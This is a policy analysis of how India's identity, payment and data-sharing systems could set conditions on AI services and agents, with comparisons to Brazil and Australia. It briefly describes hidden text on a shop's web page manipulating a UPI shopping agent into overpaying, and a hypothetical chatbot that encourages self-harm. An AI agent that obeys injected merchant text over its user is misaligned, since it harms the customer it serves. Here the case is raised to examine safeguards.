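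Offline verification suits it better. The company registers with UIDAI, and the user proves in the Aadhaar app that he is over 18. At the app's launch, a senior official said the app could verify age under India's data protection law without sharing other data, according to The Hindu's *UIDAI launches new Aadhaar app* (2026). In the EU, the company would register, declare that it will ask only whether users are over 18, and receive that answer from the wallet.

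Indian law requires a company to get consent from a parent or guardian before verifying a child offline, and the Act defines a child as anyone under 18. But the chatbot company runs the check to find out who is a child, so it cannot know beforehand when it needs that consent.

Now suppose newspapers report six months later that the chatbot has encouraged several lonely users to harm themselves. The company has checked every user's age correctly and leaked no data. UIDAI would struggle to find a breach of the identity rules, as would a European registration authority, unless the company had broken some other law. Both systems regulate what the company does with identity data, but not what the chatbot says after the age check.

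### What UIDAI could require without a new law

UIDAI could already add some conditions for the chatbot company. It has broad powers to set terms for offline verifiers, and the Act lets it issue binding directions to any organisation in the Aadhaar system. But it may use these powers only to carry out its functions under the Act, which concern identity.

| Possible condition | Position under present law |
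|---|---|
| Show that the chatbot cannot leak users' identity data | UIDAI can require this as a matter of privacy and security. |
| Tell UIDAI when the chatbot switches to a new AI model | UIDAI could probably require this if the model handles identity data. Otherwise a court might ask why UIDAI needs to know. |
| Pass a test for harmful advice | This probably needs a new law. |
| Record with UIDAI the reason for each identity check | The Act forbids UIDAI to keep this information, so Parliament would have to amend it. |
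| Refuse service to anyone who will not authenticate with Aadhaar | Only an Act of Parliament can make authentication compulsory for a service. |

The requirement in the last row limits how much pressure UIDAI can apply. A requesting entity must tell customers about other ways to prove their identity and may not turn them away for refusing authentication. These rules protect people who distrust Aadhaar or whose fingerprints do not scan. Any service using Aadhaar authentication must therefore already have an alternative, so losing access would be inconvenient but would rarely force the service to close.

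The government might be able to add a safety test without going to Parliament. It prescribes the purposes for which companies may authenticate people, so it could add one, such as age checks by AI services that hold a safety certificate. A court might object that a certificate is not a purpose. The government would also have to exclude AI services from the broader "ease of living" purpose, or companies would apply under that instead. The new rule would apply only to authentication, which the chatbot company does not need.

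An AI law would offer a firmer basis. Offline verifiers may act only for lawful purposes, so if Parliament made it illegal to offer an untested companion chatbot, UIDAI would have a good argument for penalising a company that used Aadhaar to sign up users for one. UIDAI would not have to judge the chatbot, because an AI regulator or a court could do that.

Strict conditions on the app could leave users with less privacy. A chatbot company that UIDAI refused to register could instead ask users to show the QR code on their Aadhaar cards. UIDAI says the code contains a person's name, address, photograph and date of birth. The company would still learn which users were adults, but it would also get far more personal information than the app would have shared.

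## Can a payment system make AI agents register and keep to limits?

India's payment system, UPI, can already make AI agents register and keep to limits, at least for agents that use its official channels. Since October 2025, NPCI, which runs UPI, has let software it has authorised pay shops from a person's bank account, with a cap on each payment. NPCI has also designed a register of AI agents, which is waiting for the central bank's clearance. These controls limit how much an agent can spend and show which company runs it. They do little to ensure the agent buys the right thing, because NPCI cannot see how the agent chose the goods.

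### The parties to a UPI payment

Suppose Meera pays a grocer 400 rupees with her phone:

1. She scans the grocer's QR code in her payment app, which fills in his UPI address. She enters the amount and her secret PIN.
2. The app encrypts the PIN and passes the request to the member bank that sponsors it.
3. The sponsoring bank forwards the request to NPCI, which uses the address to find the grocer's account.
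4. NPCI asks Meera's own bank for the money. The bank checks the PIN and her balance, and debits her account.
5. NPCI tells the grocer's bank to credit him, and both of them receive a confirmation within seconds.

The PIN is the bank's evidence that Meera wanted to make this particular payment. If an AI agent chose the shop and the amount for her, the bank would need her permission in advance instead. Two UPI features, UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, let her give it. NPCI's planned protocol for agents would build on both, according to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

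### UPI Circle

UPI Circle lets an account holder allow someone else, such as an elderly parent, to pay from her account. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) describes two versions. Under partial delegation, the parent starts a payment and the account holder completes it with her PIN. Under full delegation, the parent pays alone, up to 5,000 rupees at a time and 15,000 rupees a month. The permission can last from one month to five years in NPCI's own app, BHIM, according to Business Today's *BHIM introduces UPI Circle delegation for seniors, young users to transact independently* (2025).

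In October 2025, NPCI opened the feature to software and connected devices. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a law firm's summary of the NPCI circular, says this laid the foundation for payments by AI agents. The main rules are:

- An account holder can link only software that NPCI has expressly authorised.
- The software's sponsoring bank must first investigate it and evaluate its security.
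- The account holder must consent through two-factor authentication, with both devices physically close to each other.
- The software can pay only merchants in India, under the same caps of 5,000 and 15,000 rupees. In the first 24 hours it can spend no more than 5,000 rupees in total.
- Before each debit, the account holder's bank must check the identity of both the device and the user.

This is already a condition of access for AI agents. But the bank's check is about security, such as whether a thief could take control of the software, so an agent could pass it and still make poor purchases.

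Some of the rules also suit gadgets better than agents. Meera can hold a smartwatch next to her phone, but an AI agent may run in a distant data centre. According to Khaitan & Co., in November 2025, a month after the circular, NPCI had not published a list of what it would authorise.

### Reserve Pay

Reserve Pay resembles the hold that a hotel places on a guest's credit card. The customer approves a sum once, and her bank sets it aside in her account. The merchant can then draw on it several times without asking her again. Razorpay, an Indian payments company, says the maximum is 10,000 rupees for up to 90 days. In September 2026, Apetrei reported the same limit, about $105, and noted that it might change for AI agents.

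*UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*, from Pine Labs, another payments company, shows that the feature also restricts which kinds of business can take the money. The list of permitted merchant codes includes grocers, pharmacies and taxis, but not utilities, so an agent could not use Reserve Pay to pay Meera's electricity bill. A payment system can enforce this kind of limit well because the payment data includes the merchant's category.

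Customers have less control after they approve the hold. Pine Labs says the merchant does not have to notify them before each debit, whereas Autopay, UPI's feature for recurring payments, requires notice. It also says customers cannot cancel the hold in their payment app and have to ask the merchant or wait for the hold to expire. *NPCI Circulars*, a third-party digest of the rules, says customers keep control over revoking the hold, so the problem may lie in how banks and apps have built the feature. If Pine Labs is right, a customer who no longer trusts her shopping agent can cancel the hold only through the merchant, which profits from the agent's purchases.

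Some Indians already have trouble with standing permissions to pay. In February 2026, the RBI asked NPCI to examine a rise in complaints about Autopay, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026), which cites the newspaper Mint. Customers had reported debits they never authorised and difficulty cancelling. AI agents would add many more such permissions, and their purchases would be less predictable than a monthly subscription.

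### ChatGPT, P3P and the card networks

Companies began bringing AI agents to UPI before there was a register for them. In October 2025, NPCI, Razorpay and OpenAI announced a pilot of UPI payments inside ChatGPT, with Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank as banking partners. A user could ask ChatGPT to find groceries at the online shop BigBasket and pay for them without leaving the conversation. Razorpay now cites ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples of how an app can use Reserve Pay.

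Pine Labs went further in June 2026 with a protocol called P3P. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) reports that the customer first approves one mandate, and the agent then shops and pays with what the company calls "no human authentication". The first service to use P3P, a savings platform called Gullak, lets an agent buy digital gold when the price reaches the customer's target.

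P3P builds on UPI's existing mandates, including the one behind Reserve Pay. A separate system called Grantex verifies the agent's identity, enforces its spending limits and keeps an audit trail. P3P therefore has much of what NPCI plans to offer, but private companies supply it.

The card networks are working on the same problem. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay Acceptance Framework are intended to help merchants and banks recognise legitimate agents. NPCI is developing a counterpart for RuPay, India's domestic card network. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework, according to the Taiwanese news report *印度為UPI支付引進AI代理註冊 強化金融科技監管* (蕃新聞, 2026).

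A UPI payment record shows only that a grocer received 600 rupees. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates signed records of what the user asked for and what was in the basket, as well as of the payment. If Meera asked for five kilograms of basmati and the agent bought something else, these records would show the mismatch.

### The Unified Agentic Protocol

NPCI's Unified Agentic Protocol (UAP) would give all these companies a common way to bring agents onto UPI. NPCI would register each agent, verify it and authorise it to pay, without changing the underlying payment system. Business Standard explains that UPI relies on identifying people and their devices. With an agent, the system also has to establish whether the agent is legitimate, what its user has allowed it to do, and who is accountable if it exceeds that permission.

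According to Apetrei, merchants would connect to the protocol directly, and customers would set rules for when an agent may pay and how much. The plan also includes spending limits, audit trails, identity checks and a liability framework, though the sources give no details about liability. NPCI expects agents to start with small, frequent purchases such as groceries. Later they might order goods when a sale begins or buy an investment at a set price. 蕃新聞 adds that the system could eventually cover payment cards and bill payments.

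NPCI had planned to launch the UAP on 10 September 2026 at the Global Fintech Fest, an industry conference in Mumbai. Late on the evening before, the payments industry learned that the launch was on hold. Five people familiar with the matter told Business Standard that NPCI was waiting for the RBI to give the protocol the clearance it needs. Two of them expected NPCI to spend the next few months resolving concerns before seeking approval again.

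The concerns were about protecting users, working out who would be liable when an agent goes wrong, and setting standards for a technology that is still changing. One of the five said India also needs enforceable guidelines for agents, because existing rules assume a human is making the payment.

By early December 2026, neither NPCI nor the RBI had announced a clearance or a new launch date. In a speech published on 7 December, RBI deputy governor Swaminathan J. did say that banks must be able to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and let customers monitor, restrict or revoke its authority, according to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). He was speaking about agents in banking generally and gave no timetable for UPI.

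Swaminathan also asked how a bank's monitoring system could tell a payment the customer wanted from one that an agent made with her genuine credentials. If Meera gives an unregistered agent control of her phone and tells it her PIN, her bank sees an ordinary payment from Meera. The register would block unapproved agents that identify themselves, but not those that pass as their users. NPCI would therefore have to make the official route convenient enough that people do not hand over their PINs.

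### Two thousand rupees a week for groceries

In an op-ed on the planned protocol, Seth imagines a user telling an agent to keep her weekly grocery spending below 2,000 rupees and restock whatever has run out. Suppose Meera gives this instruction to an agent from a company in Chennai, and NPCI has launched the UAP on top of UPI Circle's current rules.

The company's sponsoring bank evaluates the agent's security. NPCI then adds the agent to its register, along with the name of the company that runs it.

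**Mandate.** Meera links the agent in her payment app, confirms with two-factor authentication and sets the limit of 2,000 rupees a week.

**Debit.** On Tuesday the agent orders rice, oil and vegetables for 1,450 rupees and sends a payment request with its identifiers. Meera's bank checks the identifiers and pays the shop, leaving 550 rupees for the rest of the week.

The payment log shows which agent paid which shop, when and how much. The shop has a list of the items, but only the Chennai company can show why the agent chose them.

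**Revocation.** A month later, Meera removes the agent in her app, and its next payment request fails.

UPI Circle's caps don't enforce the weekly limit, because they apply per payment and per month. If Meera allowed 8,000 rupees a month, the agent could spend it all in the first week in two payments of 4,000 rupees. Unless the UAP enforces weekly limits itself, she has to rely on the Chennai company's software to do so.

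Reserve Pay would not fully fit her instruction either. A hold of 10,000 rupees would cover five weeks of groceries, but it would not stop the shop from taking the full amount on the first day. She could approve a new hold of 2,000 rupees every week, but then she would be doing part of the agent's job. Each hold is also tied to one merchant, and Pine Labs says banks currently allow only one hold per customer, so the agent could not compare prices across several shops.

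| What happens | Would the checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| An agent that NPCI has not registered asks to link to Meera's account | Yes. |
| Her agent tries to pay 6,000 rupees for one order | Yes. It exceeds the cap on a single payment. |
| After spending 1,450 rupees on Tuesday, the agent tries to spend 900 on Friday | Only if the payment system enforces the weekly limit. |
| The agent buys a cheaper rice that Meera dislikes | No. |
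| Text hidden on a shop's web page persuades the agent to overpay, within the limit | No. |

In the last two cases, the payment passes every check that the bank and NPCI can make. The agent is on the register, the shop is genuine and the amount is within the limit. The cap keeps Meera's losses small, since nobody can empty her account through the agent. But if a dishonest shop gets the agent to overpay by 200 rupees a week, she loses 10,400 rupees in a year and may never notice.

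Individual limits also do not cap the total harm. If the same trick worked on an agent with a million users, it would take 200 million rupees a week without breaching anyone's limit. NPCI would be more likely than Meera to detect this, because it can see payments from many customers to the same shop. A sudden rise in purchases by one type of agent could be a reason to investigate, although the cause might be the shop's good prices.

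Partial delegation would protect Meera better. The agent would fill the basket, and she would check it before entering her PIN. But she would have to do this every week, and after a few months of correct orders she might stop reading the list.

### Who pays for a bad purchase

Under UPI Circle, the account holder remains liable for payments, according to Bar and Bench's *UPI on Internet of Things*. This is reasonable when a mother authorises her son to buy vegetables, because she knows him and can ask what he did with the money. It is harder to justify when a company designed the agent and Meera cannot inspect it.

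Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, proposed a different division of liability at an industry event in October 2026. He said a customer who fails to set proper safeguards in the mandate could be responsible for the result, but the regulated company behind the agent could bear the loss if the customer's instructions were clear and the agent went beyond them (Business Standard's *BFSI Summit*, 2026). Rishi Chhabra, Visa's head in India, said at the same event that existing liability rules "were defined in a human world" and would have to change.

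Under Kamdar's rule, who pays for an agent's mistake would depend heavily on the wording of the mandate. If Meera's mandate says only "2,000 rupees a week on groceries", an agent that buys the wrong rice has stayed within it, and she pays. If it says "the same brands as last month", the agent has gone beyond it, and the company could be liable. Companies would therefore have a reason to keep mandates vague. NPCI could prevent this by setting a minimum level of detail for mandates when it registers agents.

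UPI Circle's current protections are of limited help to Meera. Khaitan & Co report that companies must follow the RBI's rules on compensation for failed transactions and offer online dispute resolution. But a payment for the wrong rice did not fail, because the shop received the money and delivered the goods, so Meera would have to prove what she had told the agent to buy.

### The RBI's draft rules on payment fraud

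In November 2026, the RBI published draft rules against digital payment fraud that would bring back a human check on some transfers. Any bank customer could name a trusted adult to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. The bank would cancel any such transfer that the trusted person did not approve within an hour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The RBI first proposed this in April for people aged 70 and over. It has dropped another earlier proposal, a compulsory one-hour cooling period.

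This safeguard would not apply to Meera's agent, which pays merchants through UPI, because the draft excludes UPI transfers, payments to merchants and recurring mandates. The exclusion makes sense for human shoppers, who cannot wait at the till while a relative approves the bill. An agent that orders groceries for the next day could wait an hour, so the RBI could require a second approval for unusually large orders by agents with little inconvenience.

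The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) welcomed giving customers more control but argued that banks must remain responsible for preventing fraud and compensating victims. The same argument applies to AI agents. If registration and spending limits became a reason to blame customers for whatever an approved agent did, companies would have less reason to improve their agents.

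### Brazil's cap on less supervised firms

Brazil's central bank, which runs and regulates Pix, tightened access to it after a series of thefts in 2025. None involved an AI agent, but in each case the attackers got in through a company that already had access to the system.

In July 2025, hackers broke into C&M Software, which connects smaller banks and payment firms to Pix. Police said an employee had sold the hackers his login details for about 15,000 reais. The hackers took more than 500 million reais from one client, the payment firm BMP. In August, attackers sent about 710 million reais in unauthorised Pix transfers through Sinqia, another company that connects banks to the system.

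On 5 September 2025, the central bank capped individual transfers at 15,000 reais (about $2,800) for payment firms that it had not yet authorised, and for institutions that connect through an outside technology company. The cap took effect immediately. An institution can have the cap lifted once it and its technology supplier meet new security requirements. The central bank also brought forward the deadline for payment firms to seek authorisation, from December 2029 to May 2026, and required the outside technology companies to hold at least 15 million reais in capital.

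The cap had little effect on honest businesses, because only about 1 per cent of business transfers were larger, according to the central bank. But stealing 500 million reais would now take more than 33,000 separate transfers, which gives banks time to notice.

The thefts did not stop altogether. In October 2025, attackers reportedly took about 26 million reais from another payment firm, FictorPay, through a software supplier. That was far less than in the July and August attacks, but it is hard to say how much the cap contributed, because the central bank had changed several rules at once and there were few cases.

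NPCI could use the same approach for AI agents. It might let an agent from an RBI-supervised company spend 15,000 rupees a month, but limit one from an unknown start-up to 2,000 until it had passed further checks. New companies could then enter the market without exposing customers to large losses. But NPCI would need the RBI's clearance first, so it could not act as quickly as Brazil's central bank did.

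## Can data-exchange systems enforce consent when AI uses personal data?

India's data-exchange systems can enforce consent until a company receives personal data. They record what a person agreed to share, and her bank should release nothing else. After that, the company can misuse the data without her knowing. A newer Indian design is meant to prevent this by running the company's AI model in a sealed computing environment, so that the company never sees the data. This restricts what goes into the model and what comes out, but it doesn't test whether the model is fair or safe.

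### How Meera's bank records reach a lender

Suppose Meera applies for a loan from a company that uses an AI model to predict whether she will repay. The lender wants to see her bank statements. India's Account Aggregator system, the first working part of DEPA, gives each party a role. Her bank is the data holder, the lender is the data user, and a licensed account aggregator carries the records between them:

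1. The lender sends the aggregator a request listing the records it wants.
2. Meera reads the request in the aggregator's app and approves or refuses it.
3. If she approves, the aggregator creates a consent record and forwards the request to her bank.
4. The bank encrypts the records and the aggregator delivers them to the lender, which decrypts them.

According to the legal website Legal Wires, the consent record specifies which accounts the lender may see, for what purpose, whether it may collect the data once or repeatedly, and how long it may keep the data. The industry has agreed on templates to stop companies from asking for too much. One template, in *Fair Use Explained* (2025) by Sahamati, the alliance of companies that use the system, covers financial reporting. It lets a company collect up to 14 months of records, once. The consent lapses after a month, and the company may keep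 the data no longer than that.

Use of the system has grown quickly. Indians had given more than 450 million consents by June 2026 and were adding over 700,000 a day, according to Sahamati figures in IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026). The system supported about 8.4 per cent of India's retail and small-business lending by value in the year to March 2026, IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026) reports. The RBI plans to make the aggregators interoperable by the end of December 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits*.

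### After the records arrive

An essay in SCC Online, a legal publication, calls the aggregators "blind conduits" because they cannot read the data they carry. This protects Meera from the aggregator but also leaves the aggregator unable to tell whether the lender is misusing her records.

Meera's bank can't tell either. iSPIRT, which helped to design the system, acknowledges in *DEPA Private Inferencing* that "today there are no technical means to ensure that consent is respected". A lender might use her transactions to work out what else to sell her, combine them with other data, or keep them after the consent has lapsed. If she withdraws her consent, the lender can't collect new data, but it still has any copies it hasn't deleted.

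The law provides some deterrent, but someone has to discover the misuse before a company can be penalised. From May 2027, a company that breaks India's data protection rules could face a penalty of up to 500 million rupees, or up to 2.5 billion if it fails to keep data reasonably secure, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025).

AI makes deletion less useful as a remedy. Suppose the lender trains its model on Meera's transactions and then deletes them on time. The model still reflects those transactions, but an auditor who inspects the lender's databases will find nothing wrong.

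People may not understand what they are recorded as consenting to. Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of the State Bank of India, criticised taking a single consent for all financial products. He said most customers sign up without reading the fine print, according to Rediff's *SBI MD* (2025).

### How DEPA Private Inferencing works

DEPA Private Inferencing brings the data and the model together in what iSPIRT calls a confidential clean room, an isolated part of a computer's processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to look into. "Inferencing" means using a finished model to produce an answer, as opposed to training one.

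Suppose a loan app holds Meera's records with her consent and needs to check whether a large bank would lend to her. The bank has a credit model but should not see her records.

1. **Loading the model.** The bank places its model in the clean room.
2. **Encryption.** The app encrypts Meera's records with a public key and sends them to the clean room. The matching private key, which can unlock them, stays with a separate key service.
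3. **Attestation.** The processor produces a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, and the clean room sends this to the key service.
4. **Key release.** The key service checks that the hardware is genuine and that the clean room's code is on its approved list. Only then does it release the private key, in a form that works only inside that clean room.
5. **Answer.** The clean room unlocks the records, runs the model and sends the result to the app in a format fixed beforehand, such as "yes" or "no". It keeps none of Meera's data.

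Samyog, a non-profit set up for the purpose, approves the code and runs the key service. iSPIRT says the key service is also in a protected environment, so even its administrators cannot take the keys.

Under the Account Aggregator system, the lender receives readable records and promises to use them properly. Here, the bank's software must prove what it is before anyone can read the records, and a computer can check this for every request. UIDAI's yearly audits, which many companies missed, provided no such check.

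### Two million simple questions

iSPIRT reports that the first deployment processed more than two million queries in its first two weeks, with 99 per cent of them taking less than a tenth of a second. These are the developers' own figures, and they do not name the bank or the financial technology company that took part.

The deployment only checked whether the company's customer already had an account at the bank. This requires matching a phone or tax number against a list, which doesn't take an AI model. The deployment therefore shows that the encryption and key release can work at speed, but it provides little evidence about running a large AI model this way.

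The fixed answer format also protects people better when the question is simple. A "yes" reveals only that Meera banks there. If the format allowed free text, a chatbot in the clean room could repeat half her bank statement in a paragraph about her finances.

The bank had a practical reason to take part. Once it can read a partner's customer data, it must manage consent and deletion for all that data, and iSPIRT says banks typically have dozens of such partners. A clean room spares the bank much of that work. AI companies might accept a technical condition more readily if it similarly reduced their legal duties.

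### What attestation leaves unchecked

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is good. In iSPIRT's description, Samyog approves the clean room's code and the bank supplies its own model. If that model rejects every applicant from a poor district, the clean room will still run it and keep the evidence private.

Samyog could use the same mechanism to enforce a safety test. It could add a model to its approved list only after a laboratory had certified it, and require the processor's proof to cover the model as well as the clean room. If the start-up in Pune had needed this approval, its untested replacement model would not have matched the list, and the key service would not have released the key. iSPIRT does not propose this, and it would work only for models that run in a clean room, not for those a developer runs on its own servers abroad.

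The hardware also has weaknesses, although iSPIRT points out that WhatsApp and Signal already rely on this kind of protection at large scale. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could forge the proof and get a key service to unlock data for an unapproved program.

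The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers. But the bank could have that access, because DEPA allows it to host the clean room even though it isn't supposed to see the data. Even if the bank is honest, a dishonest employee might tamper with the server. Hosting the clean room with an independent cloud provider would reduce that risk, though Meera would then have to trust the provider's staff.

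### Training a model on data that stays put

DEPA for AI Training applies similar methods to building a model. MeitY launched a handbook for it on 31 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026).

iSPIRT illustrates the design with three drug companies that are each developing a treatment for the same rare disease. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few to train a good model of who responds to treatment. None wants to show its data to a competitor.

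The companies first sign an electronic contract, a legal agreement that software can read and act on. It states which datasets the project may use, for what purpose, and with which privacy protections. Each company then sends encrypted data to a clean room, which unlocks it only after checking that these terms are met. The clean room combines the datasets and trains the model. Only the finished model and its logs leave, and only the companies named in the contract can unlock the model.

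A contract of this kind can reliably enforce an expiry date or a list of permitted datasets. It is less useful for a term such as "only for the benefit of patients", which a computer can't check.

iSPIRT expects organisations called data collaboratives to run these projects, and thinks most will be businesses. They would usually collect the money from those who use the data, pay the data providers, and ensure that everyone follows the rules. A collaborative would therefore lose income whenever it turned a customer away. iSPIRT relies on auditors and a self-regulatory body to keep the collaboratives honest.

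The examples published so far are modest and include predicting loan defaults and finding brain tumours in scans. When iSPIRT described the software, it had not yet added fine-tuning for large language models.

### Differential privacy in numbers

A clean room hides the training data, but the finished model can still reveal some of it, because models sometimes memorise individual records. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise, so that any given result is almost as likely with or without any one person's data.

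Suppose Meera is one of 1,000 patients at a clinic, and a researcher asks how many have diabetes. The true answer is 130. A snooper who already knows about the other 999 patients, 129 of whom have diabetes, can conclude from the exact count that Meera has it too. If the clinic adds a random number to the count and reports 132 or 127, the snooper can no longer be sure.

A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any given answer by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. (A second parameter, delta, allows a small chance that this guarantee fails.) For a simple count, the average error is 1/ε. If the snooper begins by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Meera has diabetes, the guarantee limits how sure he can become:

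| ε | Average error in the count | Most the snooper can believe that Meera has diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 patients | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 patients | 62% |
| 5 | 0.2 patients | 99% |

The protection weakens with each question. If the researcher asks the same question ten times at ε = 0.5, he can average the answers to remove much of the noise, and the total ε rises to 5. Differential privacy systems therefore set a privacy budget, which limits the total ε. Each question uses part of the budget, and the system refuses further questions when it runs out. In AI training, the noise is added to the updates that adjust the model, and each round of training uses part of the budget.

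iSPIRT acknowledges that the noise can make a model less accurate. The cost falls most heavily on small groups. An average error of ten patients hardly matters in a national count of 100,000, but it would swamp a village with six cases. A model trained with strong privacy may serve people with rare diseases, or from small communities, worse than everyone else.

Differential privacy also only protects against revealing facts about individuals in the training data. Suppose a credit model learns that people who buy groceries late at night often miss loan repayments. It may then refuse Meera a loan because of her shopping habits, even if her records were never in the training data, and no limit on the inputs would have prevented this.

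iSPIRT accepts a similar limit on its AI Chain, a planned tamper-evident record of the data and steps that went into a model. It says the record will not judge whether a model is biased or unsafe, and cannot restrain companies that stay outside the system. The record could help an investigator to trace a harmful model back to its training data, but only after the harm.

### Is individual consent enough for AI training?

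In the drug example, the patients agreed to share their data only with the company that ran their trial, and many of them can no longer be reached. iSPIRT presents this as an obstacle that DEPA overcomes, and argues more generally that clean rooms remove the need for consent to data sharing because nobody receives the raw data. For training, then, DEPA mostly replaces consent with other protections rather than enforcing it.

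iSPIRT has a serious argument for this. Its blog post *Reimagining Data Empowerment for the Age of Intelligence* cites a Canadian stroke registry that had to ask each patient's permission. Few took part, and those who did were unusual: 6.9 per cent of them died in hospital, compared with 21.7 per cent of the patients who had not consented. This is unsurprising, since the sickest patients are the hardest to ask. A model trained only on the first group would have badly underestimated how dangerous strokes are. iSPIRT fears that Indian medical AI could overlook poor rural patients in the same way.

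iSPIRT also argues that consent gives people little protection in practice. Users click "I agree" to terms that permit AI training, and attackers have since extracted real names and phone numbers from models trained on such data. Withdrawing consent doesn't help much either, because removing one person's influence from a trained model may mean retraining it from the beginning.

Critics of the handbook object that it serves institutions and model builders and overlooks the people whose data they use. iSPIRT answers that one person's record is worth almost nothing alone, but a collaborative can bargain for many people and share the proceeds. This assumes that the collaborative works for the people whose data it holds. In the drug example, it signs contracts with the companies, and the patients have no part in negotiating them.

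This evidence shows that consent is not sufficient for AI training, but it can still be necessary, because people may care what a model is for as well as whether it exposes them. A patient might agree to help train a model that detects tumours but object to one that sets insurance premiums, even if neither could reveal her name. Differential privacy does not distinguish between these uses, so she can accept one and refuse the other only if she is asked, through consent or some other means. iSPIRT itself says that consent should remain wherever the law requires it.

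The law may require consent more often than iSPIRT hopes. India's data protection act regulates the processing of personal data, which includes using data as well as sharing it, and a clean room processes data even if nobody sees it. Unless one of the act's exceptions applies, a court could find that the drug companies needed the patients' consent.

For medical research, a fairer arrangement might combine the two approaches. An independent ethics committee could approve each purpose, patients could opt out before training begins, and clean rooms and differential privacy could protect the rest. Opt-outs would still skew the data somewhat, but probably much less than requiring every patient to opt in.

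### Consent managers

India's data protection law creates a new kind of company, the consent manager, which would let people see in one place which apps may use their data and withdraw consent from any of them. A consent manager owes its duties to the individual, as Rijo (2026) explains in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, whereas European cookie banners are run for the websites that install them. Privacy Laws & Business' *India's Consent Manager Framework* calls the idea "genuinely novel".

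The conditions of registration are strict. The official text, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *First Schedule*, requires a consent manager to:

- be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees
- have an independent certificate that its platform meets the Data Protection Board's standards
- be unable to read the personal data that passes through it
- keep records of consent for at least seven years and show them to the user
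- avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data
- report the results of regular audits to the Board.

A consent manager may not subcontract its duties, and its owners need the Board's approval to sell control of it. According to the law firm ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026), it is directly liable under the statute, whereas a company that only processes data for someone else can usually rely on its contract for protection.

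Registration for consent managers opened on 13 November 2026, but the Board that must decide on the applications had no members. MeitY had advertised for a chairperson and four members in May, and an official said the appointments were still not final on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Even a registered consent manager would have to wait for customers, because the provisions letting people act through one begin in May 2027, Rijo reports. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) gives 13 May 2027 as the start date for most other rights and duties. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva notes that constitutional challenges to the framework are pending in the Supreme Court.

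All of these conditions apply to the consent manager. An AI company that wants Meera's data only has to join the consent manager's platform, and the schedule does not require the consent manager to examine the company's security or models first. Meera will be able to withdraw her consent more easily if she learns that an AI company has misused her data, but she will have to discover the misuse herself.

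### Australia's accredited recipients

Australia vets the companies that receive the data. Its Consumer Data Right, which Parliament created in 2019, lets customers tell a bank or an energy supplier to send their records to another company. The four largest banks began sharing customer data in July 2020, and energy followed in late 2022.

A company that wants to receive the data must normally be accredited by the competition regulator, the ACCC. It has to show that the people running it are fit and proper, that it has adequate data protection and suitable insurance, and that customers have somewhere to take a complaint. For full accreditation, an independent assessor must also report on its security. The ACCC can suspend or revoke accreditation, which makes it an enforceable condition of access, but accreditation doesn't involve testing how a recipient's AI model behaves.

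The security report and the systems needed to pass it were expensive for small companies, so in 2021 the government introduced easier routes. A company could assess its own security if an accredited firm sponsored it, or receive data as the representative of an accredited firm that took responsibility for it. Customers could also send their data to accountants and certain other professional advisers, who needed no accreditation.

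Even so, few people used the system. At the end of 2023, only 0.31 per cent of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement, according to a 2024 review that the Australian Banking Association commissioned from the consultancy Accenture. The review estimated that the industry had spent about 1.5 billion Australian dollars on the system. The banks had an interest in stressing the cost, but the government also concluded that the system needed changing. In August 2024 it announced a plan to simplify consent, cut compliance costs and focus on a few valuable uses, such as comparing loans. It has since extended the system to non-bank lenders.

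Accreditation was probably only part of the problem. Banks that had to supply data did most of the spending, rather than companies seeking to receive it. Customers also faced long consent screens and had few useful apps to choose from.

Companies also had an easier way to get the data. Many budgeting and lending apps asked customers for their online banking passwords and copied the records, a practice called screen scraping. It needed no accreditation and gave the app far more access than the official system would have allowed. Companies that went through the security checks had to compete with companies that skipped them.

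India's system may have grown faster partly because lenders, which are already overseen by a financial regulator, did not need a separate accreditation to join. But only companies regulated in this way can receive data through an account aggregator, which excludes most AI companies. To admit them directly, India would need something like Australia's accreditation, and it would have to stop them from asking customers to upload their bank statements instead.

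## Which AI safety standards could be checked before access is granted?

Before admitting an AI service, an operator can check who runs it, whether the company has insurance and, in some cases, which version of the software it uses. Establishing how the service will behave is much harder. Current tests can distinguish a model that often cheats from one that rarely does, but each result applies to particular tasks and instructions, and companies change both all the time.

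### Four kinds of requirement

A safety standard can contain requirements about the company, its transactions, its software or the behaviour of its AI system. Each calls for different evidence:

| Subject | Examples | Who could verify it, and when | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Identity, insurance, security audit, incident reporting | The operator, an insurer or an auditor, before admission and then yearly | Firm for identity and insurance, weaker for incident reporting |
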